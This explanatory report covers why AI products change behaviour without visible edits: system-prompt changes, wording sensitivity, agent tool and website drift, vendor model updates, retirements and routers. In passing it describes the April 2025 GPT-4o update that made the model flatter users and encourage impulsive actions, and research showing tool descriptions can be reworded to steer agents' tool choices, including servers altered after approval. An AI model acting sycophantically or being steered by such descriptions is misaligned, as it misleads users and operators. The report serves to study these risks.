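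Anthropic lowered the default effort because long periods of reasoning made the program seem unresponsive. In its own tests, the lower setting had slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter. Users could switch back, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible, so the default determined how the product behaved for most people. In two related products, some paying customers could not change it, according to Fortune (2026).

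The length limits were instructions to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested them for several weeks without finding any loss of quality. It found the 3% drop, in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. Anthropic also reported that the limits reduced quality in combination with other prompt changes, so testing them alone might have missed some of the effect.

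The three changes reached different users at different times, and at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and has promised to gradually release any change that might reduce quality.

### Has sensitivity to wording fallen?

xAI and Anthropic changed what they asked their models to do. Researchers have also measured what happens when a prompt keeps its meaning and only its form changes.

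The best-known early result is from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. In prompts that contained worked examples, they varied only the formatting, such as spacing, capitalization and the punctuation between parts. On one task, this changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were still sensitive. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result for paraphrases, a 45-point gap between the best and worst wordings for Llama-2-70B-chat.

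Some of this sensitivity came from the way researchers marked the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 templates. Under standard automatic marking, which often rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation across templates of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. *JudgeSense* (2026) objects that a judge model may itself be sensitive to how its prompt is worded. But Hua and colleagues got almost the same results with two different judges, and human markers largely agreed with the judges.

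Their human check also shows that an average can hide changes in individual answers. For 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was correct. On a set of very hard science questions, that share was 48%. Strict marking also resembles real use, because in many products another program reads the model's output and, like the automatic marking, will fail on an unexpected format.

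Newer models do seem less sensitive on questions with a definite answer. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test with three very different prompts. One was minimal, one described an expert and a detailed method, and one allowed only a single letter as the answer. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 varied just as little. Turning off the models' reasoning, by contrast, cost up to 8 points, so the setting mattered far more than the wording. (A model that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary, which probably accounts for some of this stability.)

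*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that larger models within a family are less sensitive to changes in the prompt, and that training a model to follow instructions usually makes it less sensitive too. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five recent models each kept the same verdict on at least nine of ten moral cases when the cases were reworded. Ten cases are too few for a precise rate, but *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 reworded dilemmas and also found no reliable shift in four models.

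Open-ended tasks are different. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to imagine a creature on another planet and scored how novel it was. Across six wordings of the request, the average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 2.13 to 5.07 for GPT-6 Astra. Some of that range may be chance, and the wordings aren't perfect synonyms, since "organism" could suggest a plant or a microbe where "creature" suggests an animal. Still, an operator would probably consider swapping those words a trivial edit. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that newer models need less carefully chosen examples but can still be sensitive to the output format, the available tools and how a conversation is divided into turns.

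### When a prompt edit is a minor change

A prompt edit is most likely to have a minor effect when the new text asks for the same thing, the model is strong and the questions have definite answers. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) offers some evidence from the internal activity of eight small open-weight models. Asking for a different method of solving a problem moved this activity to a different cluster in 60% to 96% of cases. Merely rewording the prompt left it in the same cluster in 70% to 84% of cases for seven of the models, but in only 48% for the eighth, Mistral-7B.

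The claim fails when an edit changes what the model should do, as in both Grok incidents. It can also fail when the new line interacts with something else in the context, such as a hostile thread or another instruction. A threshold can also make it fail by turning a slightly different score into a different action.

A better measure of an edit compares the answers before and after it. Using P(a | x) again for the probability of answer a to question x, the size of the effect on one question is

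D(x) = ½ × the sum over all answers a of |P_new(a | x) − P_old(a | x)|

D is 0 if the answers keep the same proportions and 1 if the old and new answers have nothing in common. In the earlier blood-thinner example, an administrator's edit raised the share of referrals from 3% to 40% and lowered that of "two days" from 97% to 60%, so D = ½ × (0.37 + 0.37) = 0.37. Adding "not" to an instruction could bring D close to 1, while rewording the whole prompt might leave it near 0.

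D also varies by question. Deleting the hospital's sentence about referrals matters only for questions about drugs that the guidelines don't cover, so an operator who tests the edit on other questions will conclude that it was minor.

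## Why does an agent behave differently when its tools or surroundings change?

An agent chooses each step by reading text that other people control, such as tool descriptions, search results and web pages. When they change that text, the agent can act differently even though its weights, prompt and settings stay the same. Unlike the prompt edits at xAI and Anthropic, these changes often happen outside the operator's organization.

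### One task, step by step

Suppose a nurse asks the hospital's assistant to book a patient into a clinic before an operation. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop such an agent follows. The software puts the request and the descriptions of the available tools into the context. The model picks a tool and writes its arguments, the details the tool needs, such as a patient number and a date. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The model then chooses again, and the cycle repeats until it gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps.

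An outside change can enter at any point in this loop:

| Outside change | Where it enters | In the hospital assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded description | Choosing a tool | One of two booking tools now carries the label "recommended" |
| New or removed tool | Choosing a tool | A second, similar booking tool appears |
| New format or default | Sending arguments | A search covers the next 7 days by default instead of 30 |
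| New permissions | Running the tool | A tool that could only propose appointments can now make them |
| Different data | Reading the result | The clinic moves to another building |
| Redesigned website | Reading the page and choosing again | The "confirm" button moves into a menu |
| Another agent | Reading the result | The pharmacy rewrites its own assistant's prompt, and its replies get shorter |

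(Stored memories can also distort the arguments, as with the user who liked quick reviews.)

### Choosing a tool by its description

The model sees only a tool's name, description and list of arguments, not its code. To measure how much the description matters, Faghih, Wang and colleagues gave models a request and two tools that did the same thing, then edited the description of only one (*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, 2025).

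One edit added a sentence calling the tool the most effective for its purpose and recommending it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. Combining several additions, such as claims about maintenance and popularity, raised the ratio of edited to original use from about 7 to 1 to about 12 to 1. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, responded about as strongly.

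The researchers ran each request with the tools in both orders, because position also matters. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. So adding a tool to the top of a list could change the agent's choice even if the existing descriptions stay the same.

A model has no reason to prefer one of two identical tools, so these figures probably show the effect at its largest. The choice did no harm, since either tool would do, and the share of requests GPT-4.1 handled correctly stayed near 80%. The choice would matter if two similar tools searched different records.

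*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) measured the effect on correctness instead. It tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 300 requests that each came with one suitable tool. Adding outdated examples or marketing language to the tool's description lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points (only four requests), and renaming or reordering the arguments lowered it by 0.7 points (two requests). Adding a similar tool lowered it by 4.7 points. The small effect of rewording is compatible with the larger effects in the other study, because a reworded description can't lead the model to choose a different tool if there isn't one.

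### When tool servers change

Agents now get many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program called an MCP server offers a set of tools that any compatible agent can use. Liu, Hu and colleagues traced the published versions of 515 servers and found that developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version.

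They then tested 12 models on 201 tasks, using 123 servers. Another model edited the servers' code over five rounds, adding tools and arguments and rewriting descriptions, with instructions to keep the original functions working. A judge model scored each agent's task completion from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4's average fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell only from 7.15 to 6.77. Adding tools and rewriting tool descriptions were among the most harmful changes, while removing tools made little difference. The additional mistakes were mostly in planning and interpreting results, rather than in the format of the agents' calls.

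These declines don't show that updates make tools worse. In a further test with real older versions of the servers, the models scored lower than they did on the current versions (GPT-5.4 got 6.63 on the old and 7.56 on the current). The tasks came from the current servers, so using either older or newer versions may have lowered the scores.

### Redesigned websites and apps

Some agents operate websites and apps by clicking and typing. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs that mostly imitate different eras of the web. The tasks and data stayed the same. A small model, Qwen-3 VL 8B, completed between 2.6% and 21.4% of the tasks, depending on the design, when it worked from screenshots with marked page elements. When it read the page's code instead, it completed between 20.4% and 27.8%. People completed 97.1% of the tasks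 on every version.

*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) varied the appearance and content of six simple apps over more than 10,000 runs. Agents were fairly consistent within one version of an app but much less consistent across versions. The success rate of one small model, Kimi-VL-3B, ranged from 4% to 63%. Some variations contained deliberately misleading text, so an ordinary redesign would probably have a smaller effect. In *Affora* (2026), agents that received a structured description of the page, or a screenshot with numbered targets, succeeded in every tested combination of extreme themes and layouts. Changes to what the user has to do may therefore matter more than changes to color or layout.

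An agent can also fail more often when one product is replaced with another. In *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026) moved 11 phone agents from the apps of a well-known benchmark to other apps with the same functions. The average success rate fell from 38.7% to 27.3%. Part of that drop may be because developers had tuned their agents to the benchmark.

But a change in the surroundings can improve a frozen agent's performance. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, gave two models the same 255 tasks on four releases of six desktop programs. Both models did better on the newest release than on the oldest in all six programs. In QGIS, a mapping program, the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 33% to 65%. The newer release had clearer descriptions and single operations that replaced long chains of calls.

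Updates can also make an agent's saved experience misleading. In *REBASE* (2026), agents that followed steps recorded before an app update succeeded 10.1 percentage points less often than agents with no recorded steps. In 62.2% of cases, a broken step could still run but led to the wrong screen, which delayed discovery of the problem.

### Facts that change during a task

Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, tested what happens when a fact changes after the agent has read it. Claude Opus 5 had to book a suitable clinic appointment, but the clinic's location changed partway through. The researchers varied only what the confirmation page displayed:

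| Confirmation page | Correct bookings |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check, with a link to the source | 2 of 16 |
| The current location | 15 of 16 |

In a similar test with insurance claims, Opus 5 rechecked the policy without prompting and got all ten right. Claude Sonnet 5 got one of ten right, but nine of ten when the approval page displayed the current policy. The samples are small, but they suggest that a line on someone else's web page can determine whether an agent acts on outdated information.

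### How errors add up over twenty steps

A small loss of reliability at each step can become a large loss over a whole task. If a task needs n steps and each succeeds with probability p, then

P(success) = pⁿ

If a task has 20 independent steps that must all succeed, a change that lowered the reliability of each step from 99% to 97% would lower the chance of completing the task from about 82% (0.99²⁰) to about 54% (0.97²⁰).

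The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that errors at different steps are independent, and that the agent can't recover from them. Real agents break these assumptions. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed individual subtasks 94.9% of the time. The formula predicts about 35% success on a chain of 20, but the model achieved 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which didn't recheck every intermediate result in a chain.

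Errors also tend to cluster. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites repeated runs of the same tasks in which a call that departed from the usual path made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to do so. Suppose an agent runs a 20-step task 100 times, making no mistakes in 95 runs and getting four steps wrong in each of the other five. It gets 99% of the steps right and completes the task in 95% of runs, compared with 82% if the same number of errors were spread independently across steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that independent errors are "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

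The formula is a particularly poor guide to outside changes, because their effects aren't spread evenly across steps. If the "confirm" button moves on the hospital's booking site, the agent may fail at the confirmation step in every run and do everything else as well as before.

The agent is more likely to recover if it notices the problem. A study cited in *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) found that agents report plausible wrong values from a tool far less often than explicit errors. A new default that leaves out half the appointments without an error message may therefore be more dangerous than a renamed argument that produces one.

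### Servers that change after approval

A user or administrator typically approves an MCP server after seeing what tools it offers. The server's owner can later change a tool's description without changing its name, or change only the code behind the tool. Most changes are probably ordinary maintenance, but a dishonest owner could win approval with a harmless tool and then alter it.

The effect of a change to a server's tools depends on the software that connects to the server. The MCP specification, quoted in GitLab's *Implement MCP List Changed Notification handler endpoint*, recommends that servers that support change notices send one when their tool list changes. Sørnes and Zubiaga, in *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*, made a code editor reload the tools automatically when it receives such a notice. ChatGPT instead keeps a "frozen" snapshot of an approved app's tools,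 according to a reply in *MCP App updates / notification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. It doesn't use changes until someone reviews and publishes them, and an incompatible change can cause errors in the meantime.

A snapshot fixes the text that the model reads, but the tool still runs on its owner's server. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a test that repeated the same calls to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools began returning different results, although every server's recorded version number stayed the same. At least one of the seven reports current conditions, so its results should change, but the version number wouldn't have revealed an unwanted change either.

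Public registries of servers only partly solve this. The registry examined in *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) records changes to servers' entries but keeps no version history of tool definitions, so it can't show a change in what a tool does. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, and that the most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes. For an operator using ten randomly chosen servers, the chance that at least one entry changes in 30 days would be about 72% (1 − 0.881¹⁰).

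### Is this a change to the system?

Conventional programs also depend on interfaces that other people control. If the owner of a booking service renames an argument, a program that uses the old name usually gets an error, and a programmer fixes it. If the service changes its units without warning, the program may silently calculate the wrong answer. But rewording a tool's description has no effect on the program, because the program never reads it. A new tool also has no effect until a programmer writes code to use it.

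An agent reads the new text and may act on it immediately, so it can often adapt to a renamed argument that would stop a conventional program. For the same reason, a change that is fully compatible by ordinary engineering standards can still alter what the agent does. Training can sometimes prevent this adaptation, however. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a study of eight programming libraries in which models used outdated functions 25% to 38% of the time.

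Liu, Hu and colleagues give an example with train tickets. The original tool accepted two city names and returned all the trains between them. The revised description added that another tool provided station codes. City names still worked, so a conventional program would have kept getting every train. But the agent looked up the codes and searched for trains between just one station in each city. Its score dropped from perfect to 5 out of 10.

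One could object that none of this changes the system, because tool results are input, just as a new scan is input to the old image classifier. This objection is convincing when the tool results report facts. If a patient's kidney function gets worse and the assistant gives different advice, it is working as intended. If operators counted every new laboratory value as a modification, they could never call a useful agent unchanged.

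It is less convincing for descriptions, defaults and page designs. A practical test is to hold the facts constant and see whether the agent's behavior still changes. In the clinic experiment, the location changed in the same way in all three conditions, but correct bookings rose from 0 to 15 out of 16 when the confirmation page displayed the location. The nurse would see the assistant behave differently even if the hospital had changed nothing.

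## What happens when a vendor changes the model behind the same name?

An application's answers can change even if its builder edits nothing, because the vendor can change the weights or the systems that run them. The firm that built the hospital's assistant probably doesn't have a copy of the model. Its software sends each context and a model name to the vendor's servers, and the vendor decides what runs under that name.

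### What a model name guarantees

| What the vendor does | Weights | Name in the builder's request |
|---|---|---|
| Points an alias at a newer snapshot | Change | Stays the same |
| Retires a snapshot and redirects its name to another model | Change | Stays the same |
| Retires a snapshot and rejects requests for it | Change once the builder picks a new model | Has to change |
| Alters the hardware, the numerical precision or the serving software | Stay the same | Stays the same |

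According to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, an alias typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of the snapshot's release. Anthropic advised builders to name a specific version in finished products. Google pointed the alias gemini-flash-latest at a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash in May.

It can be hard to tell an alias from a snapshot. The name claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its snapshot names in between. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer couldn't tell whether OpenAI was retiring only a dated version of GPT-5 mini or the undated name too. (OpenAI's list of retirements includes both.)

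According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never updates the weights or configuration behind an existing snapshot name. But it can change the surrounding request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, which occasionally causes minor differences in behavior. Anthropic advises builders who notice an unexpected change under a stable name to suspect such an update first.

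### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known evidence that behavior can change between versions of a model. It compares the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which then ran ChatGPT, on eight tasks at a temperature of 0.1. The table gives six of the GPT-4 results.

| Task | Measure | March | June |
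|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Programming problems | Code ran as delivered and passed the tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Questions that need several searches | Exactly correct | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Opinion surveys | Answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Sensitive questions | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |

The prompt for the prime-number questions asked the model to think step by step. The March version did so, writing 638 characters on average. The June version averaged about four characters, usually just "[No]", and called 98.7% of the numbers composite. Half of the 1,000 numbers were prime, so it got about half of them right. GPT-3.5's accuracy instead rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

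These changes were larger than random variation between runs. Between the March and June versions, 27% of GPT-3.5's opinion survey answers changed, compared with 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version.

### Lost ability or changed behavior?

Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that capability differs from behavior, since a model may be able to do something and still not do it in response to a particular prompt. Vendors build a model's capabilities in a long, expensive first stage of training, which they don't repeat. They then regularly adjust its behavior with cheaper further training, called fine-tuning.

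Narayanan and Kapoor were replying to the first version of the paper, which had tested only prime numbers, so "yes" was always the right answer. They added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". In their view, neither version could tell primes from composites.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites, and the 84.0% and 51.1% come from this mixed set. The March score looks too high for a model that always guesses "prime", but these composites were easier to recognize than the ones Narayanan and Kapoor used. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about 82% of composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, while Narayanan and Kapoor had left out any number with a factor below 30. Most of the March version's advantage also depended on writing out its steps,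 since it scored only 59.6% when the prompt didn't ask for them.

In the programming test, the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks, and the testing software couldn't run it. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version 52%. The model had become better at programming, but a product that ran its output directly would have stopped working.

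The study shows that two versions of one model can differ enough to break software built on it, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed. It doesn't show that GPT-4 got worse, and Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say in general. On the medical exam, accuracy fell by only about four points, but 12.2% of the answers changed, because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was deteriorating, but asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without documentation.

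### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In ChatGPT, users see only a product name, and OpenAI can retrain the model behind it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each with new training. An update in late April 2025 made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

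OpenAI changed both the weights and the system prompt within a few days:

| Date (2025) | Weights | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| April 24–25 | OpenAI released the newly trained version | No reported change |
| Late on April 27 | Still the new version | OpenAI edited it to reduce the harm quickly |
| From April 28, over about 24 hours | OpenAI restored the earlier version | No further change reported |

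The problem came from training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial. It believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The prompt edit was a temporary measure, and OpenAI didn't report how much it helped by itself. In the Grok incidents, the prompt edits came before the problem behavior, and xAI reported no change to the weights.

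OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway, and didn't announce it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a release.

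### Three serving faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, Claude users complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for a coming version with a much longer context. It began on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Later messages from the same user tended to go there too, so the fault affected some people much more than others. Sonnet 4 was more reliable on Amazon's cloud service,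 where the share of requests sent to the wrong servers peaked at 0.18%.

On August 25, Anthropic also misconfigured some of its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. As a result, the software sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or syntax errors in code. The error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week.

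The remaining fault was in the step that chooses each token. Before the random draw, the software narrows the list to the most probable tokens. On TPUs, Anthropic did this with a fast approximate method that had a bug that could make it drop the most probable token. Anthropic had unknowingly hidden the bug in December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem, in which parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit. It removed the workaround in August 2025 because it believed it had fixed the cause. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic gave no percentages for either TPU fault.

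The token-selection bug appeared or disappeared depending on the batch size and whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms differed between platforms, and nobody connected the surge in complaints on August 29 with that day's traffic change. Anthropic announced on September 9 that it had resolved two faults, then found three days later that one of them had also affected Opus 3, according to its status report on the incident, *Model output quality* (2025).

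Anthropic now runs quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use, and has replaced the approximate method with an exact one. The exact method can slightly change which tokens the software considers, so Anthropic suggested that some users might need to readjust their sampling settings. A programmer quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time. The criticism seems fair, since such a test could check directly whether the most probable token is still on the list.

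In April 2024, amid complaints about Claude, Anthropic's Jason Clinton said that the company loaded the same unchanging model file onto tens of thousands of identical servers. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen", he added (quoted in Willison, 2024). He may have been right about those complaints, but by 2025 Anthropic was running Claude on three kinds of chip, each with its own software, so an identical file no longer guaranteed identical behavior.

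### How much notice vendors give

Vendors retire old models to free computing capacity for new ones. The minimum notice they promise varies:

| Vendor | Promised minimum notice | A recent case | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialized variants, possibly only 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4.1: October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027 | Fail |
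| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: September 30 to November 30, 2026 | Fail |
| Google | 2 weeks, according to ModelsLab | Gemini 2.5 Pro: November 2 to December 1, 2026 | Often go to another model |

OpenAI allows itself to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. It is retiring GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 after three months' notice rather than six, and gives no reason in its list of retirements. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also gives an earliest possible retirement date for most current models, usually a year after release. These dates don't apply to Amazon's main Claude service or the version Google manages, because those companies set their own schedules. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, gives customers 60 days to try a new model before any upgrade to it.

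Google's notice periods are the least predictable. The two-week figure comes from a complaint by ModelsLab, which sells access to AI models, that Google gave only 11 days' notice before shutting down Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on August 13, 2026, and eight weeks later Google was automatically sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its public changelog contains no earlier warning, although it may have emailed customers.

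On September 18, Google wrote in the same log that it was not retiring the Gemini 2.5 models and would keep serving them until further notice. Forty-five days later, it announced that it would retire two of them, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Since December 1, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from a different product line. Some of these requests may fail because the new model no longer accepts certain settings.

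People who use a vendor's own app can get much less notice than builders. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 but keep it available to builders. In June, it removed GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, from the version of its coding agent included with ChatGPT subscriptions, though builders can keep using the model until April 2027. Users in *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset...*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, said the removal came less than a week after the announcement. One complained that GPT-5.5 used up their allowance three times as fast, while another had switched to a smaller model without trouble.

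### Why pinning only postpones the change

Pinning means naming a snapshot instead of an alias. This protects the hospital's assistant from a moved alias, but only until the vendor retires the snapshot. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, lasted 14 months. The builder then has about 60 days to choose a replacement, repeat its tests and adjust its prompts. That may be enough for a small firm with a simple product, but a hospital that has to repeat a clinical evaluation could easily need longer.

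Waiting can also make the eventual change larger. A builder that follows an alias gets each new version when it comes out, possibly without noticing. A builder still using the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o has to skip several generations, since OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. Settings the builder relied on may also have disappeared. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its interface dated October 21, 2026.

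A hospital can sometimes keep using a model past its shutdown date. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for retired models, and a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep it indefinitely, though it must then maintain the model itself and may miss improvements in newer ones. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again, but for now customers can't use them. So if a nurse reports a dangerous answer from last year, the hospital may be unable to run the old model to investigate. The hospital has to collect the old model's answers before the shutdown if it wants to compare them with the new model's.

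The way a vendor retires a model affects safety too. If requests to the old model fail, the assistant stops working and the hospital finds out immediately. If the vendor redirects them, the assistant keeps answering, but with a model the hospital may not have tested. Redirection is more convenient for a shopping site, but a hospital would probably be safer with the error if staff can look up the guideline themselves.

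## What do automatic routers do to the idea of one fixed model?

A product with a router has no single fixed model, because the router picks a model for each request. A vendor can freeze every model behind the product and still change the answers by adjusting how the router picks. Unlike the switch to a new model when an old one is retired, a router's switch can happen between two messages in one conversation.

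### How a router chooses

A router is usually a small, fast model or a set of rules. It estimates something about the request and compares the estimate with a threshold.

| What the router estimates | What it does | In the hospital assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Sends hard questions to a model that reasons for longer | A question about three interacting drugs goes to the large model |
| Cost | Sends more requests to a cheap model when money or computing capacity is short | More questions go to the small model on a busy afternoon |
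| Risk | Sends sensitive or suspicious requests to a stricter or less capable model | A question about lethal doses goes to a more cautious model |

Suppose the assistant has a small model that answers 80% of questions correctly and a large one that answers 95% correctly. If the router sends a share r of the questions to the large model, the overall accuracy is

A = 0.95r + 0.80(1 − r) = 0.80 + 0.15r

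Sending 30% of questions to the large model gives 84.5% accuracy. Reducing that share to 10% lowers accuracy to 81.5%, although nobody has changed any weights. If the large model costs ten times as much per question, the average cost falls from 3.7 to 1.9 times the small model's price, so the vendor has a strong reason to make the change.

The formula assumes that routing is unrelated to difficulty, so that each model keeps its average accuracy on the questions it receives. A good router breaks this assumption on purpose. Suppose 80% of the questions are easy and 20% are hard. The small model gets 95% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones right, while the large model gets 98% and 83%. Their averages are still 80% and 95%, but the results now depend on which questions go where:

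| Share sent to the large model | Questions picked at random | Hard questions first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.5% | 86.3% |
| 30% | 84.5% | 92.9% |

A router that recognizes hard questions gives better answers when it sends 10% of questions to the large model than a random router does when it sends 30%. A vendor could therefore use the large model less and still improve the answers.

A system with a router can still be locked. If the routing rule and the models stay the same, and the choice of model depends only on the request, the whole system is one fixed function. It stops being fixed when the vendor moves the threshold, or when the choice also depends on server load or on what the user asked before. Moving the threshold can completely change the answer to a question near it, because a different model now answers. In the example, accuracy drops by only three points, but a fifth of all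 questions would go to a different model.

### ChatGPT's router in 2025

OpenAI put a router into ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Goldman (2025) explained in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that the name GPT-5 covered several models, including a fast model, a reasoning model and smaller versions of both. Many users had assumed it was one model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the router as a replacement for a menu of models that he called a "very confusing mess".

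Users complained about losing control, and developers complained about worse performance. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for some customers. It also said it had fixed faulty routing, so the router probably caused some of the bad answers. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, suspected that the router sometimes split one question among models that gave contradictory answers, but he couldn't confirm it. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, instead thought people were upset because GPT-5 wasn't noticeably better than GPT-4.

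In September, OpenAI began testing a router that chose a model based on a conversation's subject as well as its difficulty. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The router chose separately for each message, and the switch was temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

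OpenAI had earlier described this feature as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". According to The Decoder, a user's technical review found that harmless emotional or personal messages often went to a stricter model with the hidden name gpt-5-chat-safety. If the hospital's assistant had such a router, a nurse who wrote "I'm exhausted and scared I got this wrong" before the blood-thinner question might get an answer from a different model than a colleague who asked only the question.

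In December, OpenAI removed the automatic router for free users and subscribers to its $5 Go plan, but kept it for the more expensive Plus and Pro plans. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, drawing on WIRED's reporting, explains that free and Go users then got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model of its series, unless they chose a reasoning model. According to Altman, the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

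OpenAI said that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience. A source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. Those models also cost more to run. The change also ended the special routing of distressed users on these plans, which OpenAI justified by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety tests. Free users' hard questions therefore got more reasoning after August and less after December, and the second change seems to have had more to do with waiting times and cost than with answer quality.

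### Flagged requests in Codex

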